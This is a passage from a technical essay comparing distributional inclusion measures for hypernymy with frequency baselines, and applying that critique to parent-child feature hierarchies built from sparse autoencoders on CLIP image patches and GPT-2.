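They took noun pairs from WordNet, its German counterpart GermaNet, and four benchmark datasets. From WordNet and GermaNet, they set aside pairs in which one word contains the other, such as "dog" and "lapdog". These pairs are easy because the longer word is usually both the hyponym and the rarer word. Frequency alone was right on 92.81% of the 3,366 English pairs of this kind. The context counts came from about 1.9 billion words of English web text and 880 million words of German, with a window of ten words on either side.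 The table gives the accuracies without these pairs. SLQS, in the last column, measures generality differently.

| Dataset | Pairs | Frequency | Weeds precision | invCL | SLQS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet | 106,397 | 73.19% | 72.22% | 72.97% | 65.05% |
| GermaNet | 102,714 | 73.66% | 74.01% | 73.92% | 70.38% |
| BLESS | 1,337 | 62.30% | 57.52% | 63.05% | 71.80% |
| EVALution | 606 | 68.96% | 64.22% | 68.86% | 59.63% |
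| Lenci/Benotto | 1,747 | 76.48% | 77.02% | 76.48% | 62.66% |
| Weeds | 1,117 | 76.63% | 74.22% | 76.45% | 65.71% |

The frequency column shows the share of pairs in which the hypernym is the more common word. Neither inclusion measure beat this baseline by as much as one percentage point on any dataset.

Two methods that are each right on 73% of pairs could still disagree on up to 54% of them, so Bott and colleagues compared the decisions pair by pair. They found that frequency, Weeds precision and invCL mostly picked the same word. InvCL was right on hardly any of the pairs that frequency got wrong, as we would expect from the algebra above.

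They then sorted the WordNet pairs by the hypernym's frequency minus the hyponym's and cut the list into ten equal groups. In the first seven groups, the hypernym is always more common, and both inclusion measures were almost perfect. In the eighth group, some hyponyms are more common than their hypernyms, and accuracy fell. In the last two groups, the hyponym is more common, and the inclusion measures were mostly wrong. "Dog" and "vertebrate" are probably such a pair, since people write about dogs far more often than they use the word "vertebrate". A measure of how broad a word's meaning is should have kept some of its accuracy in these groups.

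For binary firings, accuracy would be 100% where the parent is the more frequent feature and 0% where it is the less frequent one, an even sharper split. A learned parent feature can be the less frequent one if it misses some of its cases. This can't happen with perfect detectors, because an "animal" detector would fire at least as often as a "dog" detector.

### Generality without frequency

A word can be common without being general. "Dog" is a more common word than "vertebrate" but names a more specific kind of animal. To separate the two properties, we need a measure of generality that doesn't simply count occurrences.

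Santus, Lenci and colleagues (2014), in *Chasing Hypernyms in Vector Spaces with Entropy*, proposed one called SLQS. It relies on the distributional informativeness hypothesis, which holds that hypernyms tend to occur in less informative contexts than their hyponyms do. "Barks" is an informative context because it leaves few candidates for the noun beside it, while "eats" leaves many. Entropy expresses this as a number. If p(w|c) is the share of context c's occurrences that are with word w, then

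H(c) = −(sum over all words w of p(w|c) × log₂ p(w|c))

Suppose that "barks" occurs with "dog" 90% of the time and with "seal" 10% of the time. Its entropy is then about 0.47 bits. If "eats" occurs equally often with 16 nouns, its entropy is 4 bits. To get E(x), we take the contexts most strongly associated with word x (Bott and colleagues used 50) and find the median of their entropies. The score is

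SLQS(x → y) = 1 − E(x) ÷ E(y)

If E is 3 bits for "dog" and 4 bits for "animal", SLQS from dog to animal is 0.25. A positive score means the second word is more general.

SLQS depends less on a word's own frequency because it measures how the word's contexts are spread over the whole vocabulary. A variant called SLQS Row measures the entropy of the word's own contexts, so it depends more on frequency. For example, a word with only 16 recorded context occurrences can't have an entropy above 4 bits, however general it is. In the 2021 comparison, SLQS Row's decisions nearly matched those based on frequency, and it scored 71.82% on WordNet.

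Santus and colleagues reported that SLQS outperformed other measures both at picking the hypernym and at telling hypernymy from other relations. In the results above, however, SLQS was the weakest of the four methods on every dataset except BLESS. But it was more accurate than the inclusion measures in the two groups where the hyponym is the more common word, so it captures some information that they don't. Its lead on BLESS fits this, because many hypernyms in that dataset are very general words.

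Even a good measure of how general a word's contexts are can miss how general its meaning is. Herbelot and Ganesalingam (2013), in *Measuring semantic content in distributional vectors*, used Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the words around a given word differ from those in the corpus as a whole. A general word should have ordinary neighbours and so a low divergence. In 1,279 hypernym pairs, the word with the lower divergence was the hypernym 79.4% of the time and the more frequent word was the hypernym 80.8% of the time, which is not a significant difference. Divergence failed on "beer" and "beverage", for example, because people use "beverage" in a narrow range of contexts, near words such as "food", "wine" and "coffee", even though every beer is a beverage.

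### A broad word and the wrong narrow word

Hypernymy is a relation between two words, but SLQS only compares how general each word is, whether or not the two are related. "Animal" is more general than "dog", but it is also more general than "rifle" and "banana", so SLQS can't reject "rifle" and "banana" as types of animal.

Multiplying SLQS by cosine similarity, a common remedy, lowers the score of "rifle" and "animal" because their contexts have little in common. It lowers the score of "Mauritius" and "Africa" less because the two words are closely related. "Africa" is the broader word, but Mauritius is a part of Africa rather than a kind of Africa. Shwartz and colleagues note that in one earlier dataset, nearly half the pairs that SLQS wrongly accepted were part-whole pairs, and in many of these the whole was the more general word.

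SLQS appeared to have no such problem on BLESS, where the hundred pairs it ranked highest were all hypernym pairs when the only other pairs were part-whole pairs. Shwartz and colleagues attribute this to the dataset. The wholes in BLESS are mostly specific things, such as "goldfish" with the part "eye", so the whole is rarely the broader word. EVALution isn't restricted in this way and may contain pairs like "eye" and "animal". SLQS ranked no higher than 13th among the measures at the same task on EVALution.

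Trained classifiers like the one that accepted most of the switched pairs make the same mistake. Levy, Remus and colleagues (2015) had already measured it in *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?*, using mismatched pairs such as "banana" and "animal". Across datasets and settings, classifiers accepted mismatched pairs about 0.94 times as often as true ones.

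The structure of the simplest classifiers explains this. A linear classifier that takes the two words' vectors side by side scores each word separately and adds the scores, without comparing the words. "Animal" therefore gets the same score beside "banana" as beside "cat". Ranking features by how often or how broadly they fire would have the same flaw, identifying plausible parents without showing which children belong to them.

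### Frequency as evidence

A defender of inclusion could reply that frequency is evidence of generality, because a broad term applies to more things and people have more occasions to use it. Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, compared verbs in WordNet and found an average frequency of 12.18 for hypernyms such as "talk" and 4.13 for hyponyms such as "whisper", on the same scale. A few very common verbs could account for much of that gap, but the 73% accuracy on WordNet nouns doesn't depend on averages. Given only the frequencies of the two words, guessing that the more common one is the hypernym would usually be right.

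The link between a word's frequency and its generality is far from strict. Herbelot and Ganesalingam point out that "time" and "man" are more frequent in the British National Corpus than "thing" and "part", although they seem more precise. The more important question is whether inclusion adds any information beyond frequency.

Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira (2022), in *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain*, provide the most direct test. They took hypernym pairs from BLESS, EVALution, Lenci/Benotto and Weeds, and separated the pairs in which the hypernym is the more common word from those in which it is the rarer word. They also corrected each measure for frequency. For Weeds precision, they shuffled the corpus's words ten times, which preserves each word's frequency but removes any real connection between a word and its neighbours. They then subtracted the average score on the shuffled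 text from the score on the real text. A frequent word has many different neighbours even in shuffled text, so it includes most of a rare word's contexts by chance, much as a dense feature includes most of another feature's firings.

| Measure | Hypernym is commoner | Hypernym is rarer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Weeds precision | 95.05% | 7.61% | 51.33% |
| SLQS | 82.69% | 42.82% | 62.76% |
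| KL divergence | 96.46% | 17.84% | 57.15% |
| *After correction for frequency:* | | | |
| Weeds precision | 46.53% | 51.88% | 49.20% |
| SLQS | 50.41% | 69.06% | 59.74% |
| KL divergence | 65.90% | 62.94% | 64.42% |

Before the correction, Weeds precision almost always picked the more common word. After it, Weeds precision predicted direction no better than chance in either half. KL divergence was still about 64% accurate, so the contexts do contain information about generality beyond frequency that Weeds precision didn't capture.

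The average column gives both halves equal weight, which understates how useful frequency is in practice, since the hypernym was the more common word in 5,503 of the 8,158 pairs (67%). The corpus was also small, at 17 million words, and subtracting a chance score is a rough correction for a measure that can't exceed 1. A larger corpus or a better correction might leave Weeds precision with some signal. Still, the test supports only part of the reply. Frequency is evidence about which word is broader, but a higher inclusion score in the direction frequency already predicts adds little to that evidence.

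Relying on frequency also hurts performance when frequency favors the wrong answer. Cheng and colleagues asked language models whether one statement follows from another and divided the test items by whether the frequencies of the verb phrases agreed with the right answer. For the largest model, LLaMA-3-70B, AUC was 84.25% on items where they agreed and 70.55% where they did not. For three smaller models, the drop was between 8 and 12 points.

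### From direction to detection

Frequency might matter less in the harder task of finding hypernym pairs among other relations. *Distributional Inclusion Vector Embedding for Unsupervised Hypernymy Detection* (Chang, Wang and colleagues, 2017) allows a comparison. One of its scores is the total of one word's context counts minus the total of the other's, which with raw counts is in effect a difference in frequency. The table gives average precision over the whole list for this difference, for the difference multiplied by a measure of similarity, and for ClarkeDE.

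| Dataset | Random ranking | ClarkeDE | Frequency difference | Similarity × frequency difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLESS | 0.053 | 0.063 | 0.056 | 0.110 |
| EVALution | 0.266 | 0.353 | 0.362 | 0.330 |
| Lenci/Benotto | 0.412 | 0.518 | 0.510 | 0.518 |
| Weeds | 0.514 | 0.695 | 0.688 | 0.682 |
| HypeNet | 0.245 | 0.375 | 0.469 | 0.359 |
| LEDS | 0.505 | 0.827 | 0.707 | 0.833 |
| Average over ten datasets | 0.232 | 0.311 | 0.315 | 0.316 |

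On average, the frequency difference did as well as ClarkeDE. The choice of competing pairs explains much of the variation between datasets. In EVALution, Lenci/Benotto, Weeds and HypeNet, the competing words are related or similar, and frequency alone had the best score or came close to it. In LEDS, the competing pairs are random combinations, and ClarkeDE was clearly ahead because it also detects whether two words are related. Multiplying frequency by similarity matched ClarkeDE there. ClarkeDE's score on the Weeds dataset is much higher than the 0.441 that Shwartz and colleagues obtained with a different corpus and settings, so small differences in this table shouldn't carry much weight.

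Chang and colleagues suspected that ClarkeDE succeeds mostly because of the size of the counts. To test inclusion alone, they scaled each word's context weights to sum to 1 and measured how much of one word's total fell outside the other's. This measure averaged 0.282 with raw counts. When they replaced the counts with scores for how strongly each word is associated with each context, it averaged 0.230, no better than a random ranking.

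### Sentences that state the relation

Phrases like "animals such as dogs" and "dogs and other animals" state that one thing is a kind of another. Linguists call these Hearst patterns, after Marti Hearst, who in 1992 proposed searching for them. *Hearst Patterns Revisited* (Roller, Kiela and Nickel, 2018) compared them with the distributional measures.

Roller and colleagues searched Wikipedia and a large news corpus for about ten such patterns and kept only pairs that occurred in at least two different patterns. This produced about 4.5 million matches and 431,000 distinct pairs. The simplest score for a pair is its share of all matches. But most true pairs never appear in a pattern, even in a large corpus. To fill the gaps, they arranged the scores in a word-by-word matrix and compressed it with a standard method, which gives similar scores to words that occur in similar patterns. A pair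 can then score well even if no sentence states the relation. They adjusted for how often each word occurs in the patterns before this smoothing, and the last column of the table shows the result.

| Task | Weeds precision | invCL | SLQS × cosine | Pattern share | Smoothed patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, BLESS nouns (AP) | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| Detection, EVALution (AP) | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
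| Detection, LEDS (AP) | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Detection, Shwartz (AP) | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| Direction, BLESS (accuracy) | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.96 |

Smoothed patterns beat all three distributional measures in eight of the nine tests, five of which appear here. The exception was LEDS, where relatedness is enough to reject the random pairs. The lead on the Shwartz dataset was negligible, and Roller and colleagues attribute the dataset's difficulty to its many rare words, which patterns seldom cover. The distributional measures were originally built from different text than the patterns, but they did no better overall when Roller and colleagues rebuilt them from the same text.

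Word frequency affects patterns too. "France" appears in them more often with "country" than with "republic", partly because "country" is a more common word. Adjusting for this without smoothing lowered AP on BLESS from 0.49 to 0.45. Most of the improvement came from filling in missing pairs.

Patterns add a record of how two words in the same sentence are related, which context counts lose. Levy and colleagues observe that "animals such as cats" adds "such" to the contexts of "animals" and separately to those of "cats", so the link between the two nouns disappears. A count of joint firings keeps track of pairs but does not record the wording that connects them. The phrases "saxophonists such as Coltrane" and "jazz by Coltrane" can each add one joint firing to a pair of features, although only the first gives a kind to which Coltrane belongs.

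## Image patches: the word measure reused on a vision dictionary

Researchers began studying inclusion in learned dictionaries by comparing dictionaries of different sizes. Bricken and colleagues trained several on the same small language model and saw what they call feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary often has several narrower features where a small one has a single broad feature. For example, their dictionary of 512 features has one feature for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits, while their dictionary of 4,096 features has three. One fires mostly on letters, another mostly on digits, and the third on strings that decode to readable text.

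### Masked cosine similarity

To trace these splits, Bricken and colleagues needed a measure of how similarly two features activate. Ordinary cosine similarity over all tokens tends to be low for a broad feature and a narrow one, because the broad feature is active on many tokens where the narrow one is silent. Masked cosine similarity looks only at the tokens where one of the two fires. If a and b are the activations of features A and B on a token, the value for B's firings is

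S_B = (sum of a × b) ÷ (√(sum of a²) × √(sum of b²))

where every sum runs over the tokens on which B fires. Bricken and colleagues also computed S_A, over the tokens on which A fires, and kept the larger of the two values. They linked two features if it exceeded about 0.4, a cutoff that kept the graph small enough to draw.

This original measure is symmetric, so it can't show which feature is the parent. The direction of the links, from coarser features to finer ones, came from the sizes of the dictionaries. The links did not form a tree, because features merged as well as split from one dictionary to the next.

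The later version uses only the child's firings. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) used it in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* to draw family trees across dictionaries of increasing size. With B as the candidate child, they multiplied S_B by the ratio of B's highest activation to A's and raised the cutoff to 0.6. If a child met the cutoff with several parents, they drew it under the one with the highest score.

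Masked cosine similarity is related to inclusion but is on a different scale. If each feature has the same strength every time it fires, S_B is the square root of P(A|B), so a cutoff of 0.4 requires an inclusion of only 0.16. A cutoff of 0.6, before the extra factor, requires 0.36. When strengths vary, S_B also depends on whether they rise and fall together. If B fires on two tokens with strengths 1 and 3, and A fires on them with strengths 3 and 1, inclusion is 1 but S_B is only 0.6.

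When two features come from the same dictionary, dictionary size can't show which is the parent. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) used frequency instead. Its dictionaries describe abstracts of scientific papers, 272,000 in astrophysics and 153,000 in computer science. For each pair of features, the method divides the number of abstracts on which both fire by the number on which one of them fires, and drops values below 0.1. It then keeps the strongest links that form no loops and points each link from the more frequent feature to the less frequent one.

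In the resulting families, parents fired together with their children more often than the children fired with each other, by a median factor of 6.87 to 11.75 in the three astrophysics dictionaries. Frequency alone could produce much of this difference, because a parent that fires ten times as often as each of its children will, by chance, fire together with a given child ten times as often as another child does.

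### A dictionary for parts of images

Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, applied inclusion to a dictionary for images. CFM, short for Concept Foundation Model, is meant to explain the outputs of CLIP, a model that learned from captioned images to give a picture and a matching text similar vectors. The version of CLIP they used divides an image into a grid of 14 by 14 patches and computes a vector for each. They smooth these vectors by pooling patches that look semantically similar according to a second vision model, DINO, then train an SAE on about 2 billion smoothed patches from a large collection of captioned web images. The dictionary has 8,192 features, of which about 12 are active on an average patch.

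The SAE is of the Matryoshka type, named after the nesting dolls. Its features come in six groups. The first group, of about 65 features, has to reconstruct each patch by itself, then the first two groups have to do so together, and so on. This encourages the early features to capture broad patterns and the later ones to add detail. It doesn't determine which later feature belongs under which early one, so Wittenmayer and colleagues look for those links in the joint firings. The score for feature i as a parent of feature j is

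C(i, j) = (sum of A_j(p) over patches where both i and j are active) ÷ (sum of A_j(p) over patches where j is active)

where A_j(p) is the strength of j on patch p. They call this a weighted conditional probability, and Grandien and colleagues later used it to build graphs for other dictionaries. If C(i, j) is at least 0.75, i becomes a parent of j.

Wittenmayer and colleagues inspected the resulting hierarchies and chose the lowest cutoff that avoided spurious children. They found that it also worked well for other SAEs and datasets. But they count parts as legitimate children, so they had no reason to choose a cutoff that separates parts from kinds.

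### The match with Weeds precision

Nothing in this formula is specific to images. With its terms renamed, it is Weeds precision, the measure that linguists had tested on hypernyms. Wittenmayer and colleagues don't draw this comparison, but anyone can check it term by term:

| Role | Weeds precision | CFM |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate child | Word x | Feature j |
| Candidate parent | Word y | Feature i |
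| Where the two can overlap | Context c | Patch p |
| Weight | x[c] | A_j(p) |
| Condition for an overlap | y also occurs in c | i is also active on p |
| Score | WeedsPrec(x → y) | C(i, j) |

Roller and colleagues write the numerator of Weeds precision as a sum over all contexts, with each weight multiplied by 1 if y occurs in the context and by 0 if it doesn't. An earlier version of CFM, called INSIGHT, uses the same formula for patches, with only the letters changed.

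Suppose, as an invented example, that a "leatherback turtle" feature is active on five patches with strengths 4, 3, 2, 0.5 and 0.5, and that a "turtle" feature is active on the first three. Plain inclusion is 3/5 = 0.60, which would fail the cutoff, but the weighted score is 9/10 = 0.90, which passes. Weighting makes the result less sensitive to the child's threshold, because the child's faint activations hardly count. It doesn't help with the parent's threshold. A patch where the parent is barely active counts in full, but would count for nothing if that threshold were slightly higher, and ClarkeDE would be stricter in this case.

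CFM's rule uses the same formula as Weeds precision, which was weak at distinguishing subtypes from part-whole and sibling pairs, so its links should be read with caution. The rule also has no condition on the reverse direction, so two features that fire on nearly the same patches would each become the other's parent. Such pairs are probably rare, since Wittenmayer and colleagues report that the graph typically has no loops.

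Chance overlap is a smaller problem than it was for words. The score expected by chance is again the parent's firing rate, which averages about 0.15% in this dictionary, so a score of 0.75 is roughly 500 times chance for an average parent. An average feature fires on nearly 3 million patches, so sampling error is also negligible.

The exceptions are very dense features, but with 12 features active per patch, at most about 16 features could be active on three quarters of all patches. For every other parent, a score of 0.75 reflects a real association, though the child may not be a subtype of the parent.

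### Cows in fields and shells on turtles

Wittenmayer and colleagues count patches instead of whole images to avoid linking things that merely appear in the same picture, such as the field and the cow in their example. Suppose a collection has 100 photographs of cows, 90 of them taken in fields. If we count whole images, the inclusion of "cow" in "field" is 0.90, and "field" becomes a parent of "cow".

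Suppose the cow covers 20 patches in every photograph, and in the 90 field scenes the "field" feature also fires on 3 of these, along the cow's outline. If all strengths are equal, the inclusion counted by patch is 270/2,000, or 0.135, and the link disappears. Counting by patch should also remove links between a boat and the sea, or between a plate and the table under it.

How reliably this works depends on how closely the features fit the objects. Wittenmayer and colleagues checked the fit against human annotations of image regions in two datasets. For each annotated region, they found the best-matching feature and divided the area the two share by the total area they cover together. This ratio averaged about 44% on both datasets. Even the best-matching feature tends to miss part of the region, extend beyond it, or both, so a few links between neighbouring things may survive.

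Counting by patch does nothing to remove parts, and it probably favours them. If the "turtle" feature covers the whole animal, a "turtle shell" feature will fire only where "turtle" does, because the shell lies inside the turtle's outline. Patches also have no equivalent of the grammatical contexts that helped filter out parts among words.

To Wittenmayer and colleagues, a link from whole to part is a success. They define a child as a specialisation or a part of its parent, and give both the leatherback turtle and the turtle shell as examples under "turtle". Their graph also contains relations that are neither:

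| Parent | Child | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Ship or boat | Sailboat | Kind |
| Alloy wheels | Rim | Part |
| Motor car | Military vehicle | Kind, roughly |
| Military service | Military vehicle | Equipment used in an activity |
| Electricity | Solar panel | Shared topic |

Another family, under "vintage lace", includes things made of the material. The "military vehicle" feature has two parents that passed the same test at the same cutoff, but a military vehicle is not a kind of military service. The features for solar panels and electricity are linked even though their images share no visual pattern. This link may come from CLIP's training on captions, which would often mention electricity beside a picture of a solar panel. The vector for a patch can carry associations from text, although the patch covers only part of the picture.

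Feature names can make such links look better supported than they are. A later feature in a Matryoshka dictionary encodes what the earlier ones don't capture, so its decoder direction can be misleading on its own. One feature's direction was closest to the word "Inspiron", a range of laptops. Wittenmayer and colleagues therefore add the directions of a feature's parents before searching for the closest word, which changes this feature's name to "baked potato", under the parent "potatoes". The new name is much better, but it partly reflects the parent that the inclusion test had already identified, so the agreement between the two names isn't independent evidence for the link.

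### What the raters judged

The user study avoided this circularity by showing people images without the features' names. It had separate tasks for single features and for links, with about 1,000 questions each and five raters per question. The raters worked through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

In the first task, raters saw the five images that most activated a feature, with the active regions highlighted, and judged how consistent they were. They rated more than half of the features "mostly" or "completely" consistent, and over 80% of raters gave at least the middle score, "somewhat consistent". This supports treating the features as recognisable concepts, which they must be before we can claim that one is a kind of another.

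The second task covered 990 linked pairs and 110 random pairs with no link in the graph. Raters saw the top three images for each feature and scored each pair from 1 to 5, where 1 meant no relation, 3 a partial relation and 5 a full relation.

Most linked pairs received a 4 or a 5. The scale measures how strongly two concepts are related, but not the type or direction of the relation. A turtle and its shell could reasonably get a 5, as could a solar panel and electricity, or even a cow and a field. Sanderson and Croft had also asked their judges to name the relation. Without that second question, high ratings are consistent with a graph that mostly links kinds to their subtypes or one that mostly links wholes to their parts.

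The random pairs don't provide a usable baseline either. Wittenmayer and colleagues excluded anyone who scored a random pair above 3, reasoning that they had probably misunderstood the task or answered at random. This is a sensible guard against careless work, as the expected pace was 15 seconds per question. But none of the remaining 158 participants could have rated a random pair above 3, so their scores can't show how often attentive people see a strong relation between unlinked features. Random pairs are also an easy comparison. A harder one would use unlinked features that often fire in the same images, much as Sanderson and Croft drew their random pairs from the same documents.

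Wittenmayer and colleagues tested the direction of the links separately, using GPT-5.5 as the judge. For each of 1,000 linked pairs, they gave it the top five images for each feature. They used it to determine first whether each feature showed a consistent concept, and then which of the two, if either, was the child.

| Judgement | Pairs |
|---|---|
| At least one feature inconsistent | 273 |
| Both consistent, but no clear parent and child | 351 |
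| Clear relation, same direction as in CFM | 300 |
| Clear relation, opposite direction | 76 |

CFM's direction was right for 300 (79.8%) of the 376 pairs with a clear relation. Frequency probably accounts for much of this agreement, as it did for words. If strengths are equal, a parent has to fire at least three quarters as often as its child to pass the cutoff, so it will usually fire more often than the child.

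The 351 pairs without a clear parent and child may include real links, because the judge also gave this answer when the images offered too little evidence. The 300 confirmed pairs include parts as well as subtypes, because the prompt told the judge to count both as children. Its examples under "dog" were a golden retriever and a tail. At most 30% of the sampled links are therefore confirmed subtypes, and the share of parts within that 30% is unknown.

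## GPT-2 features that fire inside an unrelated feature

In CFM's graph, even the links that were not subtypes usually joined related things, such as a turtle and its shell. Cao and colleagues report several pairs of features in GPT-2 small, OpenAI's 2019 language model, that have complete inclusion but no recognisable connection. They conclude that inclusion, which they call activation coverage, is not enough to identify a parent and child.

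Each dictionary has 24,576 features and was trained on activations from layer 5 of the model, using 500 million tokens from a large public text collection. Each design has versions at four sparsity levels, in which an average of about 32, 48, 64 or 80 features fire per token. At the sparsest level, the average feature fires on about 0.13% of tokens.

Cao and colleagues compared their Tree SAE with a baseline Top-k SAE, a Matryoshka SAE and a Matching Pursuit SAE. The Top-k SAE keeps only the k strongest features on each token. The Matching Pursuit SAE selects features one after another to explain what the earlier ones left over. The Matryoshka and Tree SAEs had two or four levels of features, from general to specific. In a Tree SAE, a feature can also have an assigned parent at an earlier level.

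### A dense parent without a readable meaning

Feature 3098 in a four-level Tree SAE fires on 20% of the test tokens, about 150 times the average rate. Its decoder direction is close to the first principal component of the activations, the direction along which they vary most. Cao and colleagues found no interpretable meaning in the tokens on which it fires. Yet most of the candidate children they could interpret had an inclusion of exactly 1.

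They attribute this to the parent's density, but density alone can't explain it. If the features fired independently, the expected inclusion would be 0.20, and the parent would almost never fire on all 100 tokens of a child that fired 100 times. The tokens the children fire on must therefore be related to the ones the parent fires on.

The geometry of dense features may explain this inclusion. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied features that fire on more than 10% of tokens, mainly in Gemma 2 2B. They found that dense features in both Gemma and GPT-2 small tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. Each pair describes a position along a line, with one feature covering each side. One such pair reconstructs most of the first principal component. If all of a child's tokens lie far enough to one side of that line, the dense feature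 for that side will fire on all of them. Full inclusion would then reflect a broad property of the activations that hundreds of unrelated features could share.

Better training would probably not remove these parents. Sun and colleagues took an SAE for one layer of Gemma, removed the subspace spanned by its dense features from the activations, and trained a new SAE on the remainder. The new SAE had almost no dense features. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary features did not have this effect, so the dense features appear to describe something present in the model.

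Some dense features also have a readable role. Sun and colleagues identified features that track how far a token is from the start of its sentence, features that promote next words with a certain initial letter, and features that fire mostly on nouns, verbs and other content words. Treating these features as parents can also be misleading. A feature for content words might fire on every occurrence of "dog", but that overlap would reflect a fact about the word rather than about dogs. Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense features, so feature 3098 may well have a function that nobody has identified. Until someone identifies it, we can't say what category a supposed subtype of feature 3098 belongs to.

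A researcher could deal with these cases by excluding every parent that fires on more than 10% of tokens. This would not help with parents that fire rarely.

### A "time" feature that covers party names

Feature 1343 in a two-level Tree SAE is not dense and fires mainly on expressions of time, such as "today", "morning" and the names of weekdays. Cao and colleagues examined three children that the inclusion test assigned to it. Features 7487 and 12625 fire on narrower expressions of time, with 7487 standing for "Monday". Feature 15275 fires on political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat", but its inclusion in the time feature is 1.

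The time feature is only weakly active on those political words. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* notes that the usual threshold for SAEs is zero, so even this weak activation counts as firing. Suppose the time feature has a strength of about 6 on "Monday" and 0.2 on "Republican". Raising the threshold to 0.5 would reduce the political feature's inclusion from 1 to 0 and leave the "Monday" feature's inclusion unchanged. CFM's weighting ignores the parent's strength, so it would not catch this error, but ClarkeDE would lower the pair's score.

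Weak firings like these may partly result from how the dictionary selects features. This Tree SAE keeps about 26 features from its first level and 6 from its second on each token, even if fewer are relevant. A time feature could therefore fire on "Republican" because fewer than 26 features were better candidates.

However, a higher threshold also discards weak firings, which often carry information. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, tested this on 56 features from a small language model, SmolLM2 135M. They looked at five short texts at a time and tried to pick out the one in which a feature did not fire. The feature fired at roughly the same strength in the other four. They were right 65% of the time overall and 78% of the time for the strongest firings, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy was lower for the weakest firings but still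 clearly above chance.

They also used a language model to test whether a feature's meaning changes with its strength. In this version, the feature fired in all five texts, strongly in four and weakly in one. When the four came from the strongest tenth of firings and the other from the weakest tenth, the language model picked out the weak one 51% of the time, so the weak firings were often recognisably different from the strong ones.

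No single threshold therefore suits every pair of features. A threshold of zero wrongly makes a political feature a child of the time feature, while a higher one would exclude a real child, such as a "dog" feature whose parent "animal" feature responds only weakly to some dogs. Features also differ in how strongly they typically activate, so the same threshold can be lenient for one parent and strict for another.

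### Inclusion that the dictionary may have forced

Both of these parents come from Tree SAEs, which complicates the evidence. In a Tree SAE, a child can fire only when its assigned parent fires, so every assigned child has an inclusion of 1. Cao and colleagues do not report whether the tree had assigned these children to these parents.

If the features are numbered by level, the first level of the two-level dictionary contains the first 6,144 features. The time feature would then be on the first level and its three children on the second, so the tree could have assigned all three. This isn't strong evidence that it did, because three quarters of the dictionary is on the second level. The evidence is similarly weak for feature 3098, which would be on the second of four levels, with nearly 20,000 possible children below it.

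The assignment rule makes forced inclusion more plausible. Some features stop firing during training, and the algorithm periodically assigns these dead features to new parents. It bases each parent's number of children on the total training loss over the tokens where that parent fires. A feature that fires on a fifth of all tokens accumulates far more loss than an ordinary one, so it gets many more children. The algorithm assigns it whatever dead features are available, without comparing meanings.

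A newly assigned child can fire only on its parent's tokens, so training shapes it to reduce the remaining error on those tokens. The time feature is weakly active on some political words, so this process could easily give it a political child. If that is what happened, the example shows that forcing one feature to fire only where another does doesn't make their concepts related, but it doesn't show how often inclusion is misleading in a dictionary without that constraint.

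A Matryoshka SAE has no gating, so inclusion there is a finding about the features and not a consequence of the design. Cao and colleagues give one example, parent 1605 in a four-level dictionary, with two children whose inclusion is about 0.98 or higher. Only one child shares the parent's meaning, but the paper is inconsistent about which. The unrelated child is 23918 in the appendix text but 16758 in the caption of the accompanying plot. Neither explains what the features stand for, so readers can't tell from either which is correct.

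They also describe a parent feature from an ordinary Top-k SAE, again without gating. All five of its children are related to it. The table lists the examples.

| Parent | Dictionary | Children | Inclusion | Related in meaning? | Could gating explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3098, no readable meaning | Tree, four levels | The ten with the highest inclusion | 1 | No | Yes |
| 1343, time | Tree, two levels | 7487 and 12625, narrower time expressions | Passed the test | Yes | Yes |
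| 1343, time | Tree, two levels | 15275, party names | 1 | No | Yes |
| 1605 | Matryoshka, four levels | 16758 and 23918 | About 0.98 or higher | One of the two | No |
| 451 | Top-k | Five features | Above 0.98 | Yes, one less closely | No |

In the dictionaries without gating, one of the seven named children is unrelated to its parent. If the account of parent 1605 is otherwise right, this shows that near-complete inclusion can occur without any shared meaning. Cao and colleagues chose the examples to illustrate a point, so one in seven is not an estimate of the error rate. Grandien and colleagues found the same problem in vision models, where spurious co-occurrence grouped unrelated children under one parent.

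### A condition on directions

Cao and colleagues propose a further test, the reconstruction condition, which uses the features' directions as well as their firings. Under this condition, a parent should help rebuild the part of the activation vector that represents the child's concept. On the token "Monday", for example, a time feature should contribute the general part and a Monday feature should add the details.

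To apply this, we need an estimate of the concept's direction that doesn't come from the dictionary's own decoder. Cao and colleagues train a linear probe to distinguish the tokens on which the child B fires from all other tokens, and use the probe's weight vector, d*, as the estimate. With every vector scaled to length 1, the reconstruction score of parent A and child B is

S(A, B) = min(d* · d_B, d* · d_A)

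where d_A and d_B are the decoder directions. Each product is a cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Taking the smaller of the two means that both features have to align with the concept. If the political child had a cosine of 0.6 with its probe and the time parent had 0.02, the score would be 0.02.

Comparing the two decoder directions directly with each other would not work, because training tends to make them nearly perpendicular so that they don't duplicate each other's contribution. Among pairs with an inclusion of 1, the absolute cosine between parent and child averaged only 0.044 in a Tree SAE and 0.060 in a Top-k SAE. Having nearly perpendicular directions also limits the score. If two directions are exactly perpendicular, the squares of their cosines with d* can't add up to more than 1, so the smaller cosine can't exceed about 0.71.

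The condition gave the expected results for the examples. The two time-related children scored high with feature 1343, and the political child scored much lower. For the dense feature, Cao and colleagues trained probes for the ten children with the highest inclusion. Feature 3098 ranked only within the top 20,000 of 24,576 features for alignment with them.

These results depend on d* being a reasonable estimate of the concept. The probe learns to predict when the child fires, so it inherits any mistakes the child makes as a detector. If a "dog" feature misses all poodles, its probe will treat poodles as counterexamples.

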